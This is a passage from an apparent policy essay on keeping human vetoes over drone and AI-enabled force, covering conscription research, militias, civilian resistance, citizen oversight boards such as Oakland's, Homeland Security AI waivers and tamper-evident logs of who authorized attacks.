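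Small drones can't carry a crew, so the equivalent for them is the rule proposed earlier, which requires one operator for each armed machine. Assuming each operator costs $150,000 a year, staffing a domestic force of 5,000 machines would cost $750 million a year for one shift and $3.75 billion around the clock. Even the larger figure is under half a percent of an American defense budget of roughly $1 trillion. The rule would be unaffordable in a war against an enemy whose operators each controlled 20 drones, but a domestic force doesn't have to fight such a war.

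### Did mass armies give citizens power?

Some historians and political scientists think rulers shared power because they needed ordinary people to fight. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this a "blood-equity contract", which began when states replaced knights with mass armies of peasants carrying muskets. *Forged Through Fire*, by Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, argues that modern democracy grew out of brutal military competition, and that earlier democracies quickly fell apart when elites no longer needed citizens for defense.

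If that is right, it matters why rulers needed so many soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that the railroad was the main cause of mass armies. Before railroads, an army of millions would have eaten everything along its route and starved. In their data, each additional 1,000 km of track is associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. They found no clear jump in army size after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms.

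Onorato and colleagues think that long-range precision weapons later made mass armies less useful. The share of the population mobilized was more than one percentage point lower in great powers that had acquired cruise missiles. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the link disappears when the two world wars are left out. They also connect mass warfare to progressive taxes and welfare states, but do not claim that it gave citizens a veto over their rulers.

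Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the bargain more directly. They studied 1,371 country-years in which not all men could vote, during which countries extended the vote 47 times. The chance of an extension in a given year was 11.9% with conscription during a war, 2.3% with conscription in peacetime, and about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not there was a war. As a check, they ran the same test on votes for women, whom states hardly ever drafted, and found no such effect. They conclude that governments gave the vote to men whom they were asking to risk death.

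This supports only a narrow version of the bargain idea. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and any other step toward democracy. The link they did find may also have another cause, since wars change much else in a country. Men who already have the vote would have to bargain for something else.

The bargain would weaken if machines took the risks. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said in November 2015 that it would be shameful if the first "person" through a breach ten years later were not a robot. Beauchamp, in *New War Machines*, replied that citizens' willingness to die in military service is their last bargaining chip, and that fully automated combat would take it away. The law professor Rosa Brooks, reviewing Ferejohn and Rosenbluth's book, worried that drones, surveillance and cyberwarfare were already returning power to elites.

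### Do conscripts refuse to repress?

Conscripts come from the same communities as protesters, and many protesters expect them to refuse to shoot. For *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* (2022), Cebul and Grewal surveyed Algerians online during the mass protests of 2019 and reminded some of them that the army consisted largely of conscripts. Those who were reminded expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Respondents thought that officers might want to defend the regime but that the lower ranks would resist orders. Between 1945 and 2013, nonviolent campaigns were roughly twice as likely to begin in a given year in countries with conscription, and conscription was also associated with larger campaigns and more defections.

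*Divided loyalty* (Johnson and Margulies, 2025) examined more than 36,000 protest-day events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and recorded whether soldiers appeared and what they did. It found no evidence that conscripts were less violent, and only weak evidence that soldiers were less violent where a larger share of the population served. Governments with conscription were more likely to send soldiers against protesters. This is awkward for the theory that conscripts are less willing to repress protesters, because a ruler who doubted his conscripts should have kept them in barracks.

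Both results can be true. Cebul and Grewal counted the start of organized campaigns, which are rare, while Johnson and Margulies counted ordinary protest days, most of which do not threaten a government. Conscripts may obey on ordinary days and refuse in a revolution. Protesters may also be too optimistic. For a designer, the daily data are more worrying because they record what soldiers did.

Disobedient soldiers have sometimes stopped their commanders and sometimes failed to. When several French generals tried to seize power in Algiers in 1961, conscripts refused to follow them and the attempt collapsed. In 1989 China's army, which relied on conscripts, failed to clear Beijing in May after crowds blocked its trucks, and General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city. The government brought in units from other regions, and in June they killed at least hundreds of people. In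 Syria after 2011 tens of thousands of conscripts deserted, but President Assad kept fighting with units dominated by his own Alawite minority. The Chinese and Syrian governments found enough obedient troops by choosing among their units, as would be expected if soldiers in the same unit tend to share loyalties.

Conscription does not seem to prevent coups either. Ingesson and colleagues found that it had no effect on the risk of a coup against a democracy. Argentina drafted men for most of the twentieth century, and its army still overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts helped carry out the 1973 coup in Chile. Ingesson and colleagues think that soldiers in a working army can hardly coordinate a refusal to obey orders. They also think that a conscript army depends heavily on its professional officers, whose attitudes matter more than how the army recruits privates.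 Choulis (2021), in *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, found that conscription increased the risk of coup attempts in regimes that mix democracy and autocracy, because it gives interest groups closer ties to the army. In European democracies, he and his co-authors found that it raised public trust in the armed forces.

Coups may turn out better when the army has conscripts. Vasquez and Powell (2021), in *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?*, studied more than 170 successful coups between 1950 and 2009 and found that those by armies with conscripts were over twice as likely to lead to a democratic transition. But in Koehler and Albrecht's data on coups that followed mass uprisings against undemocratic regimes, military leaders mostly acted to preserve the authoritarian system.

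Conscription might also make leaders more reluctant to start wars, but according to Margulies's *Drafting Restraint*, the evidence is inconclusive at best. A country that adopted conscription mainly to prevent coups or repression would take on a heavy burden for an uncertain benefit.

### Militias

James Madison made the classic case for an armed citizenry in Federalist No. 46, published in 1788 to persuade Americans to accept the new Constitution. He estimated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. If a tyrant controlled that army, nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it, organized by the state governments and led by officers chosen from among themselves. Madison thought the state governments were as important as the weapons because they gave people a lawful authority to rally around.

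His ratio of about 17 citizens to each regular soldier depended on each man carrying one gun. If each of 30,000 soldiers controlled 20 armed drones, the army would have 600,000 weapons, more than the militia. But cheap drones could also arm the militia. Small Wars Journal notes that a $3,000 commercial drone with a 3D-printed explosive can blind a radar worth millions, and Ukrainian volunteers have built drones in small workshops. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on a rationalist forum, is less hopeful about citizens' chances. It predicts that operational knowledge and mass-produced smart weapons will decide wars, and a government would usually have more of both.

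Switzerland's constitution says that its army is in principle a militia, and professional soldiers make up only a small part of it. Able-bodied men must serve, and women may volunteer. A typical recruit trains for 18 weeks and then returns for several three-week courses over the following years, for a total of 245 days. Soldiers may keep their rifles at home but no longer keep the ammunition there. Men who object to military service can do civilian service, which lasts one and a half times as long. In 2013, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to abolish conscription by 73% to 27%.

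This arrangement spreads military training widely and leaves few full-time soldiers for a plotter to command. It hasn't always prevented repression. During the general strike of November 1918, the army sent Zurich mostly rural units, whose soldiers had little in common with the striking workers. In Geneva in 1932, recruits with only a few weeks' training fired on an anti-fascist crowd and killed 13 people. In both cases the authorities chose which units to send. A law could remove that choice by having a court draw units for domestic duty by lot.

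Elsewhere, militias have often served one faction. In 1898 local units of the state militia joined white supremacists in Wilmington, North Carolina, who overthrew the elected city government and killed many Black residents. Mussolini turned his party's Blackshirts into a state-paid militia in 1923. Koren and Mukherjee (2021), in *Civil Dissent and Repression*, show that militias and other auxiliary groups strengthen a government's ability to repress by complementing its police, so a ruler can use each where it suits him.

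Militias differ mainly in who joins and who commands them. A militia that anyone can join tends to attract people who already want to fight for a cause. A compulsory one draws from every party, as long as the government doesn't exempt its opponents or pick officers for their loyalty. Each region should therefore have its own authority to appoint officers, as Madison planned.

### Military service returns to Europe

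Several European countries have recently brought back or extended military service, after a long decline in conscription that Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) trace to the world wars. In October 2025, Croatia's parliament voted 84 to 11, with 30 abstentions, for two months of compulsory training, and expected about 4,000 recruits a year, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Sorra vezetik vissza a sorkatonaságot Európában* (2025). The first 800 or so recruits reported for training in March 2026. At least ten EU states now have conscription, according to Antena 3's *Care sunt țările europene cu serviciul militar obligatoriu și unde este voluntar*.

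Denmark started its new 11-month military service, up from four months, on 3 August 2026 with about 1,600 recruits. Defense News' *Denmark begins extended military conscription in response to Russia, Trump* (2026) links the change to security pressures in the Arctic. Germany has required young men to register since January 2026, but enlistment is still voluntary. If too few volunteer, the Bundestag can decide to make it compulsory, possibly with a lottery.

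The reported reasons for the return of military service in Europe are the threat from Russia, doubts about American protection and a shortage of recruits. Realitatea's *Serviciul militar obligatoriu revine în Europa*, a survey from August 2026, names the security situation and staffing and mentions no civic purpose. France has moved away from a civic purpose. EUobserver's *Austria to decide on compulsory military conscription, amid wave of European remilitarisation* reports that President Macron described the month of national service he introduced in 2019 as a way to take part in "the life of the nation", but justified the new ten-month voluntary service by the "needs of the armed forces". Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, has argued for a compulsory period of social or military service to bring people together. That reason is civic but unrelated to refusing orders. No government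 appears to have argued that conscripts would make a coup or repression harder.

Norway selects only about 9,000 of 60,000 eligible young people, and in Denmark volunteers fill most places and a lottery supplies the rest. Choosing the most motivated recruits makes sense for fighting Russia, but it makes the army less like the population and so weakens whatever check conscripts provide on improper orders. The French volunteers will serve only inside France, on tasks that include counter-terrorism, so an improper domestic order could well reach them. A government that wanted this check would fill such units by lot.

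### If drones decide battles

The best evidence on how many people an automated force needs comes from Ukraine, which still needs a mass army despite using drones on an enormous scale. President Zelensky put its forces at 880,000 in January 2025, and in 2024 Ukraine lowered the draft age from 27 to 25 to find more soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and Zelensky sought to make a million in 2024. People have to build, carry, arm and repair these machines, and infantry still hold the trenches. Larger drones need many people too. The US Air Force estimated around 2011 that keeping one Predator patrol in the air around the clock took about 170 people.

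But relatively few people do the killing. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, has claimed that it has about 2% of the country's military personnel and causes around a third of Russian losses. He has a reason to exaggerate, but arithmetic makes the claim plausible. A million drones a year is about 2,700 a day. If each team of three launches ten a day, some 820 people on duty could launch them all. Even if bad weather, jamming and rest meant ten times as many were needed, they would be less than 1% of Ukraine's forces.

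Ground attacks are also using fewer people at the front. In December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade said that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only uncrewed machines. People piloted the machines remotely, so the attack was not autonomous. Armies want drones that choose their own targets partly because of jamming and, according to UnHerd, partly because operators near the front are open to attack.

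Whether large numbers of people can still block the use of force depends on how long the force has to operate. In a war that lasts years, an army uses up its drones within weeks and depends on hundreds of thousands of workers, drivers and soldiers, who could all stop cooperating. A coup may take one night. A plotter with 500 drones in stock and 25 operators flying 20 each can ignore the factory workers, because he doesn't need more drones until after he has won. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 28% chance that none will, and the plotter could probably replace one or two who did.

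A large army also doesn't help if the plotter can leave it in barracks. Designers should therefore focus more on how many people a particular operation needs than on how many the country employs. Under the one-operator rule, an operation with 500 drones would need 500 operators. Storing the ammunition under a separate authority, as suggested earlier, adds people whom the plotter must persuade that same night.

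### Civilian-based defense

Even a plotter whose coup succeeds needs other people afterward. Civilian-based defense means preparing a population and its institutions to refuse to work for an invader or usurper, through strikes, noncooperation and protest. It doesn't rely on soldiers refusing to shoot, so it is attractive if the soldiers are machines. According to slides published by the research firm NSI (2020), the winner of a war between robots can declare victory but still depends on the loser accepting defeat.

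In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on them, and the government fled. But a general strike shut down the city, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after about four days. When Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, civilians removed road signs and broadcast from hidden radio stations. The Soviet Union could not install a new government as quickly as it had planned, but it succeeded by April 1969.

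Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, against 26% of violent ones. Chenoweth has since reported that about one in three nonviolent campaigns after 2010 succeeded. Kuehn and Eschenauer write that scholars agree that the response of the security forces, especially the military, is key to the outcome. Protesters greatly improve their chances by winning over soldiers, which they cannot do with drones, so past success rates probably overstate how well civilian resistance would do against an automated army. However, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates note in *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) that the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause more defections is limited and mixed.

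Noncooperation also has less effect on a ruler who doesn't need the population. An invader who wants the land, or a dictator who lives on oil exports, can tolerate a strike for a long time. If AI systems could do the work of the civil service and the banks, strikes there would also lose their effect. An enemy willing to kill many strikers may break the strike, though this would leave fewer people to run the economy.

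Civilian-based defense therefore works better as a supplement to an army than as a replacement for one. Lithuania's national security law of 1996, for example, provides for unarmed civil resistance alongside military defense. The preparation would cost little. A law could forbid officials and banks to carry out payments for anyone who took office by force, and let the central bank freeze the government's accounts if a court confirmed the seizure of power. Staff should be able to stop the payment system by hand, because a usurper who controlled the software could otherwise make payments without them. A freeze would do little in the first hour of a coup, but a ruler who could not pay his drone operators, technicians and suppliers would soon have trouble keeping them.

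## Citizen boards that oversee police and security AI

Ordinary citizens can sit on a board that reviews what the police or a security agency wants to buy and how it may use it. This involves them earlier than soldiers and operators, who can refuse only after a government has bought the machines and somebody has given an order. Most of these boards deal with cameras and license plate readers, not weapons. But a government needs surveillance to find the people it wants to arrest, and a city that wanted citizens to review armed robots would probably use the same board.

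| Power | What the board can do | How the agency can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend yes or no to elected officials | Persuade the officials to ignore the advice |
| Write rules | Draft limits on use | Break them without anyone noticing |
| Inspect | Read records and question staff | Hand over records late or incomplete |
| Publish | Tell the public what it found | Claim that the material is secret |
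| Approve | Block a purchase until it agrees | Borrow the equipment or another agency's data |
| Suspend | Stop the use of something already bought | Leave it running |

A citizen board is part of a distributed veto only if it has the power to approve or suspend an agency's use of AI. A board without that power can embarrass the agency, which sometimes works, but the agency doesn't need its agreement.

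### How Oakland's commission works

Oakland, California, has one of the best-documented boards, the Privacy Advisory Commission. Under Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015), it has nine unpaid members, at least six of whom must live in the city. The mayor appoints them for three-year terms, and five council members must confirm each one. The ordinance favors a mix of privacy lawyers or activists, people with police experience, auditors, computer security professionals and advocates of open government. Elected officials and people with a financial interest in a company that sells surveillance equipment cannot serve. Removing a member requires a stated cause, a hearing and six council votes.

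Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out what happens when the police want a new surveillance tool:

1. Before they apply for money or ask for bids, the police notify the commission's chair, who puts the matter on the next agenda.
2. They submit an impact report, which covers cost, risks, alternatives and other cities' experience, and a use policy, which says who may use the tool, for what, and how long the city keeps the data.
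3. The commission recommends that the City Council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the police can go to the council without one.
4. The council votes in public. To approve the tool, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no less harmful alternative would work as well.
5. Every year the police report on how they used the tool. If the council then withdraws its approval, they must stop using it.

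Residents can sue if the city breaks these rules, and any secrecy agreement with a supplier that conflicts with them is void. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the police may use an unapproved tool and report to the commission afterward. They must return any equipment acquired for the emergency within seven days unless the council approves it or allows more time.

The commission only advises, but it has influenced the rules. It spent 18 months developing the original ordinance, which the council passed unanimously, according to the City of Oakland (2018). CityLab (2019) reported that two commissioners had proposed a ban on face recognition. The 2021 amendments extended the ban to other ways of identifying people remotely by their bodies or voices, and to software that predicts crime. The emergency exception does not apply to these bans.

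### The cameras the commission would not endorse

Flock Safety, an American company, makes cameras that read the license plate of every passing car and store the results in a database that police can search. Oakland has about 290 of them. In autumn 2025 the police wanted a policy that would let them add private camera feeds to the system. The city's privacy commission voted 4–2 against the policy, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*, a digest of local reporting. Two commissioners resigned the following month, and one of them sued the police department, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*.

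Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reports that a council committee then deadlocked 2–2 over the contract after more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against it. A month later the full council approved it 7–1, with added conditions. According to the aggregator Particle News, these include a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, two separate approvals for any new data sharing, and independent audits every quarter.

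The city never signed the contract. Urbach, in *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract*, found in November 2026 that the cameras were still running and that neither the city nor the company would explain. A local reporter interviewed in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) guesses that they operate under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. So the expansion the commission opposed has not happened, but its vote was not the reason. The new data-sharing conditions probably don't bind the company either, because they are part of the unsigned contract.

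The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission had seven members in September 2025, according to its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025), and only three of them were still listed the next July. On 4 June 2026 five members attended, the minimum for a valid meeting. They voted 5–0 on every item, including the plate readers, finding that the system's benefits outweighed its costs and that it protected civil liberties. The minutes, in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), record no discussion of the drone report. The agenda for the next meeting, in July, included allegations that two regional intelligence networks had accessed the plate data in violation of state law. If the allegations are true, the commission's finding on civil liberties was premature.

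Empty seats weaken a board even if nobody intends them to. If each member attends a given meeting with probability 0.85, a nine-member board that needs five present will almost always have them, but with only six members about 22% of its meetings will fail. In Oakland a failed meeting helps the police, because the 90 days keep running. The council can limit the problem by filling a seat itself if the mayor proposes nobody within 90 days. But that second 90-day period restarts each time the council rejects the mayor's candidate, so a dispute between them can leave a seat empty for a long time.

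### San Francisco's robots

In November 2022, San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots armed with explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake (Lauer 2022). City law required a second vote. When it took place a week later, after protests and worldwide press coverage, the supervisors banned the use instead.

San Francisco's supervisors barred police robots from using deadly force in a second vote, which Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) called unanimous. EFF, a digital rights group, and ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* both put the vote at 8–3, and the ACLU piece adds that five supervisors had switched sides. The ban applied only "for now", and the supervisors sent the policy back to a committee that could still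 propose allowing robots in limited cases, according to Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022).

The compulsory second vote seems to have changed the outcome, because most of the public learned of the plan from the first one. Requiring two votes at least a week apart on any armed machine would place almost no burden on a police department.

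### Cancelled contracts, 2025 and 2026

Dozens of American cities and counties have dropped Flock, mostly because of what other agencies did with the data. Mountain View ended its contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access its data without the local police knowing (Gokhale, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025). Fresno's police found unauthorized searches by agencies in other states, some of which gave "immigration" as the reason. The city dropped Flock but wants a new supplier of the same technology by the end of 2026 (Fresnoland, *Fresno drops Flock*, 2026).

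On 16 November 2026, San Diego's city council unanimously withdrew permission for the police to use license plate readers, during the yearly review that the city's surveillance ordinance requires. Five months earlier, a majority had voted to continue using them. Four days before the November vote, news broke that police had used the system in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly involved. The department denies any misuse. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the 500 cameras will stay up until the city and the vendor, Flock, agree on removing them. In El Cerrito, near Oakland, cameras were still up in August, after the deadline for their removal (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*).

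Other cities kept the cameras. Costa Mesa's council voted 6–1 to continue but wanted stricter terms. Three months earlier, a former officer had pleaded guilty to using the system to look up his wife and another woman (Los Angeles Times, *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras, renegoiate terms of city’s contract* (2026)). Berkeley renewed its contract for a year but refused to add drones and more cameras (KTVU, *Berkeley renews Flock but blocks significant expansion of network*). Richmond switched its cameras off in December 2025 as a precaution. Three months later it voted 4–3 to extend the contract, after a councilman said police had been unable to help a trafficked teenager while the cameras were off (KTVU, *Richmond votes to extend Flock cameras amid privacy concerns* (2026)).

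Elected councils made nearly all of these decisions, often after a scandal. Citizen boards either advised or had no role.

### Has anyone measured whether boards work?

No study appears to have compared police conduct in cities with and without a surveillance board, so nobody knows how much misuse such boards prevent. The boards also have little evidence about the tools they judge. Fresno's police chief said that Flock had helped solve 42 of 128 shootings and 16 of 25 murders in the first ten months of 2026, but those figures don't show how many her officers would have solved without it. San Diego credits its 500 cameras with helping in 941 cases since 2023, or fewer than two per camera.

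The criminologist Ian Adams told Fresnoland that no study has yet shown that the cameras help solve violent crime. He co-wrote a working paper, not yet peer reviewed, that attributes an 11% fall in vehicle thefts to them. A board could get better evidence by requiring the police to install cameras in a random half of the chosen districts first and comparing the two halves a year later. It could test its own value by auditing a random sample of searches from before and after it gained the power to inspect them.

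### Appointment, election or lot

Whoever appoints a board can choose people who will agree with him, but appointment also makes it easy to include experts, whom a board needs to understand a 40-page technical policy. An appointed board can be less cautious than elected officials. In Albany, Oregon, the Public Safety Commission recommended in May 2026 that the city turn its plate reader back on, and the elected council refused 4–2, according to KLCC's *Albany City Council decides against reactivating Flock camera* (2026).

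Elected members are harder for a mayor to control, and they respond to public pressure, as happened in San Francisco. They also have to win the next election, perhaps soon after a frightening crime.

Drawing members by lot, as courts do for juries, would stop anyone from choosing friends as members. But the majority on a small board drawn this way can easily differ from the majority of residents. If 40% of residents oppose a purchase, there is a 27% chance that opponents will be a majority on a board of nine, and about a 2% chance on a panel of 99. Members may also change their minds after hearing the evidence, which is one reason to have a panel. A sensible design would have appointed experts study a proposal and write the rules, and a larger panel drawn by lot vote on it. Service would have to be paid and hard to decline, or the panel would consist mostly of people with strong opinions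 and free time.

### Secret work

National security agencies can keep the relevant facts from any of these boards. Some ordinary oversight rules also do not cover secret work. For example, the Department of Transportation (2026) excludes AI in national security systems from its AI policy and leaves it to separate rules.

Federal grand juries show that citizens can keep secrets. Courts draw 16 to 23 people from lists of residents for each jury, which meets in secret to decide whether prosecutors may bring serious charges. The jurors hear only the prosecutor's side and nearly always approve the charges. But in August 2025, during the deployment of troops in Washington, a grand jury there refused to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer.

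A similar panel could review secret uses of AI and publish only totals, such as how many exceptions an agency made in a year. Its members would need security clearances, which the government grants, so the government could reject anyone it expected to object. A court should therefore review each rejection, and the next person drawn should fill the seat.

### The Homeland Security waiver

The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration agency ICE, supervises its own AI. Its January 2025 directive banned several uses, including improper large-scale surveillance and relying on AI alone for law enforcement decisions, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. A revised version that took effect in September 2026 keeps the bans but lets the department's chief AI officer waive "any requirement", "including prohibited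 uses of AI at DHS".

The waiver has limits, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The officer must consult the relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons. He cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy, so a waiver cannot make illegal surveillance legal. An agency may also have a good reason for an exception, for instance if a rule blocks a harmless tool. ICE has a new $125 million contract meant to enable the monitoring of a million people, and a spokesperson said the agency would check any AI used under it against the directive.

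Critics object that the Department of Homeland Security can exempt itself from its own AI rules. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date. He argued that a rule the department can switch off is not a rule. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

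The critics are right that one official can now approve a use the bans forbid. That official must consult others but doesn't need their agreement. No waiver appears to have become public. Even waivers of the Pentagon's weapons directive require notice to Congress. Oakland's council can repeal its ban on face recognition, but only by a public vote.

The revised directive requires human oversight only for "high-impact" AI, and the department also decides which of its systems qualify. In July 2026 Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department, changed an identity-checking app for travelers from high-impact to not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had previously published, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. If an outside panel had to approve waivers and downgrades, the department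 could not exempt its systems on its own. Having waivers expire after 90 days would limit the harm from a bad one.

### When a higher government overrules the board

States can abolish local boards. Nashville's voters created a police oversight board in 2018, and in 2023 Tennessee's legislature replaced such boards with committees that cannot investigate complaints themselves. In 2024 Florida barred local boards from investigating police misconduct. A board written into a state constitution would be safer from the legislature, but few states are likely to adopt one.

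A city board has no authority over federal agents. It can try to keep the city's data from them, but this failed in Mountain View without the police there noticing. Likewise, if a city banned armed police robots, a federal agency could still bring its own.

### Has a refusal stopped force already under way?

No citizen board's refusal appears to have stopped police or soldiers who were already using force. San Francisco's supervisors stopped a use of robots before it began. San Diego's council did stop something in progress, but it was surveillance, and the vote came four days after the news. Boards may also meet too rarely to act in time, since Oakland's commission usually meets once a month and President Yoon's martial law lasted six hours.

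A board can still affect what happens on such a night if the machines need its approval in advance. Oakland's ordinance lets the police go ahead without the commission when it takes too long to decide, and keep using older tools until the council votes. Armed machines should have the opposite rule, with permits for domestic use that expire each year unless the board renews them. The chips described earlier could enforce the expiry date. A mayor or minister who wanted the machines would then have a reason to keep the board's seats filled.

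The same rule would let officials who dislike the police disarm the robots by leaving seats empty. A city could accept that risk, as with other vetoes on domestic force, but a citizen board should not be able to switch off air defense. Yearly permit reviews are also far too infrequent to stop a coup, so people on duty, such as the five holders or the judge, must keep the power to halt an attack in progress.

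## Records of who authorized force

Courts and citizen boards can act only on what they learn about a use of force, and most of that comes from the army or police department that used it. Wu and colleagues, who count the smallest group able to make an action happen, treat control of the official account of events as a separate power. Someone who cannot launch a drone may still be able to withhold or rewrite the record of the launch. If a force needs three signatures to fire but its commander keeps the only log, he can later change whose signatures it shows.

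### Fingerprints, chains and trees

The software fingerprints described earlier come from a hash function, a calculation that can produce a fingerprint for any file, whether a one-line order or an hour of video. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that others can detect any later change or deletion. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If a commander alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 changes its fingerprint too, so he has to recompute every later entry. A computer can do this in seconds, so the chain protects the record only if an outsider holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. Without that copy, he could also delete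 the final entries without detection, for example to hide last night's attack. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a log for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that its chain detects altered or reordered entries but not missing final ones.

Chains are also slow to check, because a court needs every entry between an old order and the latest fingerprint to connect the two. A hash tree avoids this. In a log of four orders, A to D, the computer fingerprints each order, then fingerprints A's and B's results together, then C's and D's, and finally those two results together. The last value is called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the log's keeper supplies D's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The court fingerprints C, combines the result with D's fingerprint and then with the combined fingerprint of A and B, and checks that the final value matches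 the root.

A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) orders needs 20 rounds of pairing, so the proof that it contains a particular order consists of 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A similar proof, of at most 21 fingerprints, shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies both proofs for public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Speed is not an obstacle either. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, reports recording more than 1,750 events per second, a rate at which a million orders would take about ten minutes.

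### Outside witnesses

The root protects the log only if people outside the army keep a copy of it. A witness is an organization that regularly receives the latest root, checks a proof that entries have only been added since the last root it signed, and signs the new one. If the army has changed an old entry, it cannot supply this proof, and an honest witness will refuse to sign. Crosby and Wallach point out that this protects events logged before the log's keeper turned dishonest. A usurper who takes over the log cannot rewrite earlier approvals undetected, but he can add false entries.

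Whoever controls the log could also keep two versions and show one to the courts and the other to the legislature. Laurie and colleagues concede that their design does not prevent this by itself. Requiring several witnesses to sign each root, the hash that summarizes the log, makes it harder. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If four must sign, the roots need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. But under the stricter rule, any two witnesses could stop the log from getting a valid root by going offline.

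Witnesses have to be independent for the same reasons that people who approve attacks do. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. An army's witnesses might include the supreme court, the legislature's audit office, a state government run by the opposition and a university abroad.

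Sharing roots with outsiders reveals very little, because nobody can work back from a root to an order. The number of entries reveals more. If the log normally grows by ten entries a night and one night grows by 400, a foreign witness can guess that something is happening. The army could hide this by adding blank entries so that the log always grows at the same rate.

### What an entry should hold

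The table uses the earlier example of twelve drones sent against artillery near a border town.

| Part of the entry | In the example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The signed text, and the earlier draft whose box included a farmhouse | What people approved and what changed |
| Approvers | Three signatures, any refusals, and the withdrawal at 14:50 | Who agreed, and when |
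| Rule relied on | Three of five, for an attack outside the country | Whether the attack needed more approvals |
| Software version | Fingerprints of the drones' software and model weights | Whether inspectors had tested this version |
| Sensor data | Fingerprints of the images the holders saw and of the drones' video | What people knew and what the drones detected |
| Outcome | Seven drones struck and five turned back | Whether the attack stayed within the order |

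Outcomes and corrections have to be separate, later entries, since nobody can amend the original. The log should also include refused orders, because otherwise a commander who asks 20 groups until one agrees will leave a record of a single, properly approved attack.

If an AI system prepared the order, the entry needs more detail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording an agent's inputs, actions, results and rejected plans. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would link each technical change to the approvals and waivers behind it, so an investigator could see who had allowed an untested update. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a surveillance system for a military camp that requires users to click to acknowledge each report and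 logs the clicks to ensure that they made informed decisions. Clicks are less informative than these other records, because users who acknowledged every report without considering it would produce the same log.

To keep commanders from learning who refused, the record can replace the approvers' names with a fingerprint computed from the names and a long random number. If the fingerprint were made from the names alone, a commander could fingerprint every possible group of signers and compare, since there are only ten ways to choose three people from five. Whoever keeps the random number can later reveal the names to a court.

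### Gubrud and Altmann's proposal

Cryptography could also let rival states check each other. Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use it to declare their conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). A state would commit to a list of its forces without revealing it, and inspectors could check parts of it later.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, applied a similar idea to drones. Since inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a human command, and no army would let foreigners read its software, they proposed checking afterward whether a person had controlled a particular attack:

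1. The control station records the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores the record's fingerprint and the time of the attack command. The state keeps the record itself.
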